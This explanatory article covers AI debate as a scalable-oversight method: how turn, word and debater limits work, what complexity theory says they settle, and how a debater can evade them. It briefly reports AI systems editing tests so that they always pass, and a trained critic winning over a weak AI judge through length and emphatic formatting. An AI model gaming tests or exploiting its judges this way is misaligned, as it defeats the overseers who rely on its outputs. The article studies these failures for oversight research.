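# Bounded debate protocols and whether debater limits can be evaded

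## What is AI debate, and what do its rules limit?

AI debate is a method for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot reliably judge without help. Two AI debaters argue for competing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which debater has won. Each debater is rewarded for winning, in the hope that telling the truth is the best way to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

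Developers train AI systems by scoring their outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For some tasks a program can do the scoring, by checking a number against the known answer or running tests on code. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that a program can't score in this way, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science and submits a paper with its code. The quality of the work depends on many small decisions, each with several defensible options, and on unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing whichever looks most surprising. Even an expert would find the finished work very hard to judge directly. Bad scoring is also harmful. In slightly misconfigured coding environments, AI systems have edited the tests so that they always pass, and some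 of those systems went on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

Irving and colleagues group tasks by how much a supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks. A person cannot perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In a third group, a person cannot judge the output even when they see it. A developer could train a second system to point out flaws, but those flaws may also be hard to judge, and the criticism may itself be flawed. Debate continues this series of objections until the judge has enough information to decide. Asking the system to justify itself does not remove the need for an opponent because, as UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out, people may be no better at judging a superhuman system's justification than at judging its behaviour.

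### The basic game

The simplest version, as Irving and colleagues set it out, has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

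The suggested instruction for the judge in step 4 is to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. Each debater picks its own answer, so none has to lie. Experimenters often change that rule to measure how well lies do. For instance, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one debater a true statement to defend and the other a false one. Debate is mainly a training method, and once training is over, a user can stop after step 2 and take the answer.

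Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It does not stop when the judge first feels sure, because at that point the judge may have forgotten about passports or may not know about the expedited service.

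This exchange leaves out a lot, including the beaches, the February temperatures and the merits of Hawaii. If Alice used her second turn to say "wait, Hawaii", she would lose, because switching concedes that Bali beat Alaska. All the relevant points and counterpoints form a tree that may be far too large to show anyone, and the debate follows a single path down it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between two strong players is evidence about which opening was better, and a novice can count the score at the end. A single path is good evidence only if both players are strong enough to pick the path that matters.

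Debate relies on an assumption, stated by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, they expect both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at any Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by departing alone. Whether it holds in a given setting has to be tested. Their own early test used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that could name the digit 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen bright pixels. Two programs that could see the whole image then argued for different digits, one honestly and one not, by revealing three pixels each. When the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, so that the lie could shift during play, the figure fell to 74.4%. These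 results are encouraging but limited evidence, because a debater in this game can choose pixels misleadingly but cannot misreport one, while a debater arguing in words can make false statements.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent. Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant its answer and allowed the judge to ask it questions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the AI defend whatever answer it had produced itself, which makes the comparison fairer because the consultant doesn't have to argue for an answer it would reject. They also distinguish judged debate from other methods called debate, in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote, with no judge to persuade. The limits discussed below concern judged debate.

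### The judge in theory

Theorists cannot prove much about a real person judging a debate from a transcript, so they replace the judge, often called the verifier, with something simpler. Li and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions with yes or no but whose workings nobody can inspect. The debaters and the judge may all consult the oracle, and the theorist counts how many consultations a set of rules requires. The oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, which is a large simplification of any real judge.

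Irving and colleagues let the judge be any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They match three kinds of supervision to three classes of yes-or-no questions. A judge working alone corresponds to P, the questions that such an algorithm can answer without help. A single AI that has to justify its answer corresponds to NP, the questions where the algorithm can confirm a "yes" once it is given the right evidence. For example, a timetable without clashes may be hard to find, but it is easy to check. Debate with enough turns reaches PSPACE, the questions that an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a capped number of moves. The result for debate assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

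### What the rules limit

A limit is any rule that bounds a debate, and there are five main kinds. The first limits the number of debaters, which is nearly always two, although Irving and colleagues sketch versions with more.

The rules also limit the number of turns. Carro and colleagues allowed three per debater. Irving and colleagues give no ideal number, but they suggest checking whether a debate has run long enough by asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If every new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, the debate has not settled the question.

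Debate rules can also limit message length, since a cap on the number of turns doesn't limit how much a debater can write in each one. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to stay within 100 words a turn so that human judges would keep paying attention. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker AI as judge. They tried caps of 50, 100 and 150 words on criticisms and rebuttals, but not on solutions, and enforced them with a penalty that grew with the excess.

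Depth applies to debates that proceed by decomposition, where a debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and an agreed aggregation rule turns their answers into an answer to the claim. In a recursive debate, one sub-claim becomes the topic of the next round, its defender breaks it down again, and so on until the judge can decide the remaining piece directly. The depth, *d*, is the number of levels, and the width, *q*, is the number of sub-claims at each step. In one example from Li and colleagues, the claim is that a statistical assumption is justified. Each sub-claim is that a particular published paper is correct and supports the assumption, and the rule is that a majority of the sub-claims must be true. A full decomposition ends in *q*<sup>*d*</sup> sub-claims. With 99 papers at each step and three levels, that is 970,299 sub-claims, and the judge decides only one of them in a single run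 of the debate.

The last kind of limit is on how much the judge reads, and it can be far tighter than any limit on what the debaters write. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure it as the number of bits the judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict, and they deliberately define this measure without limiting the transcript's length. One debater might write out an enormous calculation while the judge looks only at the line the other debater disputes.

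### What the limits are for

One purpose is to save the judge's time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that human time is typically among the most expensive resources in supervision, and Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts so that people need to judge only some of the debates. The judge's attention is also limited. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three consecutive statements at once. In theory such a judge is still good enough, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and then counting the score. They suspect that real people working this way would make more mistakes.

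Limits also keep the honest debater able to reply. Capping how much one side may say limits how much the other has to answer, and alternating turns let each debater respond before the argument moves on. But a limit that is too tight can prevent the honest debater from replying. If the holiday debate ended after the two opening answers, Bali would win even if the passport could not arrive in time. Turns to reply also do little for an honest debater who cannot find the flaw, which happens when the false step is among many sound ones.

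The remaining purpose is to stop a debater from winning by writing more. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues put no cap on the critic's messages. The messages grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer criticisms. Caps of up to 150 words restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also acknowledge that a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error that the judge would have understood from a longer explanation, so a word cap that serves the third purpose can work against the second. Presentation could still sway the judge under the 150-word cap. The critic began using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, although the accuracy of the solutions stayed stable.

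Irving and colleagues use a different defence against volume. To win, a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, however many arguments the opponent has made. Competitive debating between people instead penalises a speaker who leaves any point unanswered. The one-flaw rule lets a short debate stand in for a large tree of arguments, but only if judges apply it. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, a human judge may still side with Bob because of the moving one.

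### Evasion

A debater evades a limit by following its wording while causing what the limit was meant to prevent, so whether a move is evasion depends on the limit's purpose. Breaking an argument into parts can be legitimate, and the protocol of Li and colleagues requires Alice to do it. It becomes evasion when the parts together use up the judge's time, leave the honest debater unable to answer, or persuade the judge because there are so many of them.

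Evasion can take two forms. In one, a debater splits an argument into several. Suppose messages are limited to 100 words and Alice's case against Bali would take 1,000. She can spread it over ten messages if the rules give her enough turns, or compress it into a dozen one-line objections and offer to defend any of them. Either way, every message stays within the limit. Bob has the same limit, but he may need a whole message to refute one of her one-line objections.

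The other form splits a debater into several. Carro and colleagues limit each side to three turns of 100 words, or 300 words in all. If Alice's position had three debaters, each with the same allowance, it would have 900 words, and no debater would have broken a rule. Adding debaters is easy for a developer, because a debater is a role that a model plays. Carro and colleagues ran both sides of every debate on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both parts. A debater can split its argument on its own initiative, but extra debaters with their own allowances can enter only if whoever runs the debate admits them.

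## What can a debate settle in a limited number of turns?

In theory, the number of turns determines how hard a question a debate can settle. Irving and colleagues show this by modeling the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, *H*, which answers "true" or "false".

### What each turn adds

With no turns, the judge computes *H*(*q*) from the question *q*, so the debate can settle problems in P. If Alice may make one statement, *x*, before the verdict, she wins whenever some statement would make the judge answer "true". In symbols, this condition is ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), where ∃ means "there is". The debate can then settle problems in NP, with Alice's statement as the evidence.

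If Bob may reply with a statement *y*, and wants the judge to answer "false", Alice needs a statement *x* that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies: ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where ∀ means "for every". The holiday question has this form if the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice wins only by naming a destination that no alternative beats, so two turns are enough to find the best one, however many destinations there are. If Alice may speak again, she needs an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement that convinces the judge. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every", because each debater chooses what to say after hearing the other.

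| Turns | What Alice needs in order to win | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since the judge decides alone | P |
| 1 | A statement that the judge accepts | NP |
| 2 | A statement that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies | Σ<sub>2</sub>P |
| *n* | A winning line through *n* alternating statements | Σ<sub>*n*</sub>P |
| Polynomially many | The same, with more turns for longer questions | PSPACE |

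The classes Σ<sub>1</sub>P, Σ<sub>2</sub>P and so on are levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Most complexity theorists believe, without proof, that each level contains questions that the level below does not. In the last row, the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, which is much less restrictive than a fixed cap. Three turns for each debater, the limit in Carro and colleagues' experiments, would keep an idealised debate at the sixth level however long the question was.

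*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the first debater also proposes the answer. That debater must be able to defend a "no" as well as a "yes", so a debate with 2*n* turns covers only questions at level 2*n* for which both kinds of answer can be defended. The judge doesn't have to read all of a long debate, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits it must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

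### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a few turns can settle a question with a huge number of parts. Suppose the question is how many primes lie between 0 and 1,023. The true total is 172, but Alice says 173. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. The lower half contains 97 and the upper half 75, so if her two figures add to 173, at least one is wrong. Say she claims 97 and 76. Bob points to the upper half. Alice then has to divide her 76 between 512–767 and 768–1,023. Again at least one figure must be false, and Bob points to it.

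Each exchange halves the range, so after ten of them Alice is making a claim about a single number, such as that 1,007 is prime. The judge divides 1,007 by 19, gets 53, and Bob wins. If Alice had given the true count, 172, and the true count for each half, Bob would have had no false half to point to. Alice therefore does best by telling the truth at the start.

The full argument for the total consists of 1,024 checks, but the judge makes only one. One is enough because if Alice's total is false, her figure for one of the halves must also be false, then her figure for one of the quarters, and so on down to a single number. Bob has to follow only one such chain of false figures. Doubling the range adds one exchange, so a debate about all of the roughly 10<sup>30</sup> numbers with up to 100 binary digits would take 100 exchanges. A lower limit on exchanges leaves the judge more numbers to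 check. If the rules allowed only five halvings of the original range, 32 would remain.

The same method can shorten an argument that seems to need telling from beginning to end. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a simulation with about a million steps. She states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains an error, and after 20 halvings they disagree about a single step. But Irving and colleagues point out that this fails if the simulation involves chance. Alice can choose the random events so that each step is plausible by itself but the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob then has no false step to point to, even though the argument as a whole is misleading. Irving and colleagues are also unsure how well the method works when the parts of an argument combine in more complicated ways than addition.

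### What the result assumes

The result for PSPACE assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. In the example of counting primes, Alice has to know the total, and Bob has to know which half is wrong. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> steps, although the judge would only have to do some arithmetic and test whether one number is prime. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies protocols that also limit the honest debater's work. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

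Lechner and colleagues object that even very advanced AI systems are unlikely to solve the hardest NP problems, let alone the hardest problems in PSPACE, because they are still subject to the limits on physical computers. They think an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. Training also may not find a winning strategy even when one exists. Earlier theory assumes the debaters already know how the judge would respond to every possible debate. In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges and have to learn which one they face from one verdict at a time.

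In this setting, a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which debaters make at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but *k* wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes over a long run. Debaters do worse because they see only the verdicts, never the correct answers. The result holds even for debaters who cooperate to learn. If a turn limit sometimes leads the judge to the wrong verdict, it could therefore do much more harm in training than one would expect from the judge's error rate.

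### The image experiment of 2018

Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits was an early test of very short debates before a fallible judge. With four pixels revealed, the classifier's accuracy was 48.2% when the pixels were chosen at random and 85.2% when debaters chose them. With six pixels, the figures were 59.4% and 88.9%. Reducing the number of pixels from six to four therefore lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points with random selection, but by less than 4 with debate.

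The two tests are not quite comparable. With random pixels the classifier picked from ten digits, while in a debate it had the easier task of comparing two claims. But the liar played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and won if any of them succeeded. The debaters were also unusually strong, because they were search programs that tested 10,000 continuations on the judge itself before each move, which a debater facing a person could not do.

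When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit, the honest side's success rate with four pixels fell from 85.2% to 59.7%, a much larger drop than with six pixels. Irving and colleagues explain that committing in advance reduces the range of arguments the debate has to cover. Alice's totals in the prime example also reduce that range.

### When there are too few turns

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied feature debate, a model simple enough to calculate the error that a turn limit causes. A world is a list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1, like the brightness of the pixels in an image. The answer to the question is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on some of these features. Both debaters see the whole list, and each names an answer. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time for *N* rounds, so the judge sees 2*N*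 features. Neither debater lies about a feature, because the judge could check it and punish the lie.

The judge starts with correct probabilities for the possible worlds, updates them on the revealed features, and ends with an estimate of the answer. Each debater's score is the distance from its opponent's answer to that estimate, minus the distance from its own answer to the estimate. The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the true one.

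If the question depends on no more than *N* features, the judge's estimate ends up equal to the true answer, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, whatever the opponent does. With one more relevant feature, this can fail. Suppose each debater has three turns (*N* = 3) and the question is whether four gauges all read exactly 1. Each gauge is equally likely to show any value from 0 to 1, and all four do read 1. The honest debater reveals three of them, and the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant features. The judge still assigns zero probability to the fourth gauge reading exactly 1, so its estimate is 0 and the error is 1, the largest possible.

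The average error can also be large. Suppose there are four switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number are on. The debaters have six turns between them, enough to reveal every switch if they cooperated. But either debater can keep at least one switch hidden by refusing to reveal any. The judge's estimate then stays at ½, so the error is ½ in every possible world. Kovařík and Carey chose these questions to make debate fail, so the examples show that it can fail but not how often it would.

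Under the same rules, counting the primes from 0 to 1,023 would take 1,024 rounds if each feature recorded whether one number was prime. The earlier debate took ten exchanges because Alice could make claims about whole ranges. Kovařík and Carey leave such high-level claims out of their model but consider them critical to debate's success. The effect of a turn limit therefore depends heavily on whether a debater can commit to a summary and let the opponent attack any part of it.

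A dishonest debater can also use up the available turns by stalling. In Kovařík and Carey's version, one feature represents an unlikely problem and another represents an equally unlikely fix. In the holiday debate, these are the passport and the expedited service. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. The question may contain many such pairs, or one problem may need *k* separate fixes, so that the honest debater needs *k* turns to answer a single turn of stalling.

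The order of speaking matters too, because nobody can answer the final argument. Kovařík and Carey compare the judge's final estimate when the debater arguing for a high answer speaks last with the estimate when the debater arguing for a low answer does. They prove that every answer between those two estimates is optimal for a debater who wants to win. If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.2, some optimal answer must be at least 0.3 from the truth. They suggest reversing the speaking order as a check, since a large change in the result is a sign that the debate is not tracking the truth.

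The digit experiment fits this pattern. When the liar could change its story, the honest side won 81.5% of six-pixel games if it moved second and 67.4% if it moved first. When the liar had to commit to a digit, the honest side won 90.4% moving second and 87.4% moving first. But the check misses some failures. In the gauge example, the estimate is 0 in both orders, but the true answer is 1.

### When a short debate is nearly right

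Debate does better when each argument is an independent piece of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a particular car. Kovařík and Carey measure the judge's belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. Each debater's best strategy is to present its strongest arguments, and the order of speaking no longer affects the result.

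A tight limit can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the judge starts at log-odds of 0, one side has a single argument worth 3, and the other has five arguments worth 1 each. All the evidence together gives 3 − 5 = −2, a probability of about 12%. If each debater has only one turn, the judge ends at 3 − 1 = 2, or about 88%. With five turns each, the debaters can present all the evidence, and the judge reaches 12%. In this example the limit favours the side with one strong argument over the side with many weak ones. In general, the judge's error in log-odds is the difference between the amounts of evidence the two sides have not had time to present.

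If the debaters present their strongest arguments first, the judge can bound that error. Suppose a question depends on at most 20 features, each debater has had five turns, and neither debater's last argument moved the log-odds by more than 0.1. The ten remaining arguments can move the log-odds by at most 1 in total. A judge who ends at 90% knows that the full evidence would support a probability between about 77% and 96%. The judge can also stop early once the losing side's remaining turns could not change the winner.

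Kovařík and Carey also analyse debates in which each argument carries only limited information. A debater reveals one binary digit of a feature's value per turn, rather than the whole value, starting with the most significant digit. The judge learns from each argument which half of the remaining interval contains the value. If the value is 0.6, the first argument narrows it to between 0.5 and 1, and the second to between 0.5 and 0.75.

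They assume that later features matter less, so that changing feature *i* by some amount changes the answer by at most *L*/2<sup>*i*</sup> times that amount, where *L* is a constant. Either debater can then keep the error small without the other's help, by revealing more digits of the important features and fewer of the rest. They prove that after *n*(*n* + 1)/2 rounds the error is at most *L*(*n* + 2)/2<sup>*n*+1</sup>. With *L* = 1, this gives about 0.31 after 6 rounds, 0.11 after 15 and less than 0.01 after 55. They also give a simpler bound of *L*/2<sup>⌊√*N*⌋</sup> after *N* rounds, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down, but their proof supports it only for longer debates. The four gauges do not meet the assumption, because a tiny change in any one of them can change the answer from 1 to 0.

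### Getting more from the same number of turns

The judge in feature debate ignores that the debaters choose what to reveal. A more suspicious judge might wonder why the opponent never mentioned the fourth gauge. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) analyses which rules work best for a listener who can take the debaters' choices into account. In its model, five equally important considerations each support one of two decisions, which gives 32 possible combinations, and the right decision is the one that at least three of them support. The debaters know all five, cannot lie, and may raise only points in their own favour. If one debater could present three arguments, the listener would always decide correctly, but the rules allow only two arguments in the whole debate.

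If a single debater speaks and the listener accepts any two arguments, the listener makes a mistake in ten of the 32 cases, those in which the debater wins with only two considerations in its favour. A better rule puts considerations 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, and accepts two arguments only if they come from the same group. A debater with three considerations on its side always has two in one group, so it never loses unfairly, and the number of mistakes falls to four. The best rule has the debaters give one argument each in turn and accepts only certain replies to each opening argument, which reduces the mistakes to three. If the debaters have to speak simultaneously, the best rule leads to five mistakes on average. How the listener interprets the arguments therefore makes a large difference, but no rule removes all the errors that the limit causes.

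Some questions will need more turns than any practical debate can allow. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge reward a debater who admits this and can justify the admission. Suppose the question is who wins a certain game under perfect play, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice can claim that 100 moves are too few to decide it. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that Alice was wrong. Otherwise the judge accepts that the debate cannot settle the question. This rule would be useless if debaters could always win by pleading ignorance, but developers would notice that. If Bob could not win by pointing out that Alice should have admitted ignorance, she might give a confident answer instead, and developers might not notice.

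## Does limiting the number of debaters change anything?

Suppose Alice, Anna and Amy argue on the same side, with three turns each. They want the same verdict and read the same transcript before each turn, so if Alice had all nine turns, she could say everything the three of them would have said. In general, one debater with *k* × *t* turns can do anything that *k* allied debaters with *t* turns each can do.

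A limit of three turns per debater does little to restrain a side that can add allies, because two debaters get six turns and ten get thirty. A limit of three turns per side cannot be evaded this way, since the allies have to share those three turns.

The extra turns can decide a debate. In Kovařík and Carey's model of independent evidence, arguments add up in log-odds. Suppose each side has five arguments worth 1 each, so the evidence is balanced, and each debater has one turn to present one argument. With one debater per side, the judge stays at 50%. If one side adds four allies, it presents all five of its arguments while the other side presents one. The judge's log-odds are then 5 − 1 = 4 in favor of the larger side, a probability of about 98%.

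Adding allies to both sides only makes the debate longer. With three turns each, three debaters per side take 18 turns, compared with 6 for one debater per side. This moves an idealised debate from the sixth level of the polynomial hierarchy to the eighteenth. Two debaters with nine turns each would reach the same level.

### When allies do add something

The argument assumes that the allies know the same things and are equally capable. If Anna has read a medical database that Alice has not, she adds evidence as well as turns. Each ally may also have its own computing budget, so three allies can use three times as much computation as one to search for arguments. A limit on turns per side does not restrict either advantage. To remove both, a developer has to give the two sides the same models, information and total computing budget.

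Another assumption is that the judge ignores the number of speakers. A judge may treat three messages from three debaters as three independent opinions. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to a side's log-odds for each extra speaker on that side. In a balanced debate, two extra speakers would raise the judge's confidence in their side from 50% to about 73% without any new argument, even if the three debaters split the turns that one would have had. Labelling each message only with its side would remove this effect.

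Limiting the number of debaters would not stop allies from repeating a point, and a single debater with the same number of turns could repeat it just as often. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that when AI judges discuss a case among themselves, an argument that comes up early and often can become an anchor, which the judges organise their discussion around instead of reconsidering the question. This is a possible explanation drawn from case studies.

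Debaters on the same side may also have different goals. Irving and colleagues sketch a version of debate in which a new pair of debaters, Alice<sub>*n*</sub> and Bob<sub>*n*</sub>, speaks at each step *n*. The judge decides which of the two made the better statement, and each debater's reward depends only on the decision about its own pair. Alice<sub>7</sub> then has no reason to defend a lie or mistake by Alice<sub>2</sub>, whereas a single Alice would lose by admitting it.

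This makes the judge's task harder. An amateur who watches a whole game of Go can tell who won, but may not be able to tell which moves were mistakes. Finding good strategies is also harder in theory. An algorithm can solve a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time if the game is small enough to write out as a table. With more than two players, the problem belongs to PPAD, a class for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

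Debate with many separately rewarded players can reproduce any two-player debate if every Alice gets the same score. Irving and colleagues know of no natural way to do the reverse, so they think the many-player version may be stronger, though they did not test this.

### Questioning a copy that has not seen the later debate

The argument about pooled turns also fails when some debaters see only part of the transcript. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), used this fact to deal with ambiguity. They ran debates between people about physics puzzles, including one about an iceberg containing an air bubble. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over.

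"The iceberg's displacement" has at least two meanings here. The displacement of the ice alone increases, but that doesn't make the water spill over. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would, but that displacement doesn't increase. The opponent can therefore say it meant only the ice when the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, and say it meant both when the honest debater disputes that the increase makes the water spill over. In principle the honest debater could explain this to the judge, but in practice the explanation was hard to follow and did not work reliably within a small character limit.

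Cross-examination prevents the opponent from choosing a meaning to suit the attack. The system saves a copy of a debater immediately after it makes a statement, and the other debater can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack. If it consistently says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it consistently says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

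Barnes and colleagues limited each question and each answer to 200 characters. A debater could ask the copy the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. The questioning happened outside the main debate, so the judge spent no time on it unless a debater presented an exchange, which then replaced one of that debater's arguments.

Cross-examination makes lying harder by adding copies of a dishonest debater as extra players on its own side. A single debater taking all the copies' turns could not have this effect, because it would remember where the debate had gone and adapt its answers.

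### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and Christiano say in *Debate update* (2020) that cross-examination extends the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power. In NEXP, as in NP, the right evidence is enough to confirm a "yes", but the evidence may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. For example, the question might be whether a timetable without clashes exists for 2<sup>100</sup> lessons, given a short rule that determines which lessons clash. Such a timetable would be too long for anyone to write out or read.

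Barnes and colleagues illustrate the gain with a long computation. Halving it repeatedly, as in the simulation debate, works only if Alice can give the exact state at each halfway point. If a state is too large for the transcript, a dishonest Alice can describe it only vaguely. Some readings of her description may fit the first half of the computation and others the second, even if no single reading fits both, so Bob cannot tell which half to attack.

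Cross-examination lets Bob ask a copy of Alice saved at the start for any digit of any state. If the copy would answer consistently, its answers form a complete record of the computation, which nobody has to write down. Bob can narrow the error down to one half of that record, then half of that, and so on until he reaches a single false step, which involves few enough digits for the judge to check. If Alice now gives a digit that differs from the record, Bob asks the original copy for the same digit several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

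Bob has to know what the copy would say about an exponential number of states. Barnes and colleagues assume he does, because the debaters are copies of the same model and both have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues had already suggested bringing the debaters' knowledge closer together by letting each read the other's internal activations from earlier steps. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily trivial to refute.

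Most of the theoretical gain disappears when debaters have realistic limits. Barnes and Christiano write that if the debaters can take only a polynomial number of steps, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class close to NP except that the judge may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. Cross-examination can still help with ambiguities that one question would resolve, and Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several practical examples.

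They also worry that training might never settle down. A debater under cross-examination benefits from being predictable to the copies on its own side but unpredictable to the identical model on the other side. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates cannot coordinate in secret and lose if they choose different moves. They think such a game has no equilibrium for training to settle into.

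### Do the copies count?

A "two-debater" protocol with cross-examination uses more than two players. If each debater puts one question to ten copies, the debate has 22 players. Anyone limiting the number of debaters must therefore decide whether copies count. A limit of two rules out cross-examination if all copies count, but if none do, a side can bring in allies and call them copies.

Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a copy speaks only when questioned, knows the debate only up to the statement in question, and cannot start a new argument. A sensible rule could exempt copies that meet these conditions and count every other copy's turns towards its side's total.

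Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues proposed a substitute with two teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two, A and B, debate. If A suspects that B has changed the meaning of an earlier statement, B's partner reads the debate up to that statement, along with any notes B has written, and answers the same question. A's partner then reads the whole debate and guesses which of the two answers came from B's partner. If the guess is correct, A's team wins the debate. If B has been consistent, the two answers should be hard to tell apart.

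Barnes and colleagues had not tested this method. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that a random guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose has a reason to challenge even when B has done nothing wrong. Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version called team debate, in which the absent teammate only answers the cross-examination questions without seeing the later debate. Both versions encourage debaters to write clear notes about what they mean.

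### The theory of competing provers

Complexity theorists, who call the debaters provers, studied isolation long before AI debate. Gutoski (2010) explains in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* that a judge who asks a single prover random questions can decide any problem in PSPACE. With two provers who cannot communicate, the judge can decide any problem in NEXP, even though both provers want the judge to say "yes". This works because the judge can compare their answers, as a detective does after interviewing two suspects separately. Adding more isolated provers does not extend the class.

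Isolation also helps when the provers are opponents. In a refereed game, the judge exchanges private messages with two provers who argue for opposite answers. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) describes the main results, which Feige and Kilian published in 1997. Games with one round of questions and answers can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Games with a polynomial number of rounds can decide exactly those in EXP, the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and lies within NEXP.

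The table assumes unlimited debaters and a polynomial number of turns.

| Debaters | What each debater sees | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Two opponents | The whole transcript | PSPACE |
| Two teams of allies | The whole transcript | PSPACE |
| Two opponents | Only its own exchanges with the judge | EXP |
| Two allies without an opponent | Only its own exchanges with the judge | NEXP |
| Two teams of allies | Only its own exchanges with the judge | At least NEXP |

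The second row follows from pooling the allies' turns. The last row comes from work by Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, which Gutoski summarises. They analysed teams of isolated provers as games of imperfect recall, in which a player forgets some of what it knew earlier. A saved copy of a debater is like such a player because it answers without memory of the later debate.

Extra provers help only if they are strictly isolated. Gutoski studied two competing teams of two provers, in which teammates could coordinate their answers in any way that did not reveal to one what the judge had asked the other. When each prover answers just one question, these teams can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. One prover on each side can decide the same problems, so the extra provers add no power.

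These theorems treat the judge as an exactly specified algorithm. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the single-prover theorem fails when the judge can consult an oracle for human judgement, and that Feige and Kilian's algebraic techniques do not carry over to that setting. The results therefore show that isolation can matter a great deal in principle, but not how much a human judge would gain from it.

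### One honest debater among several

Research on cloud computing covers cases where dishonest debaters outnumber honest ones. In this setting, a customer asks several companies to run the same computation and wants the right answer without repeating the work. Kol and Raz's protocol gives the customer the right answer, with a small chance of error, if at least one company is reliable.

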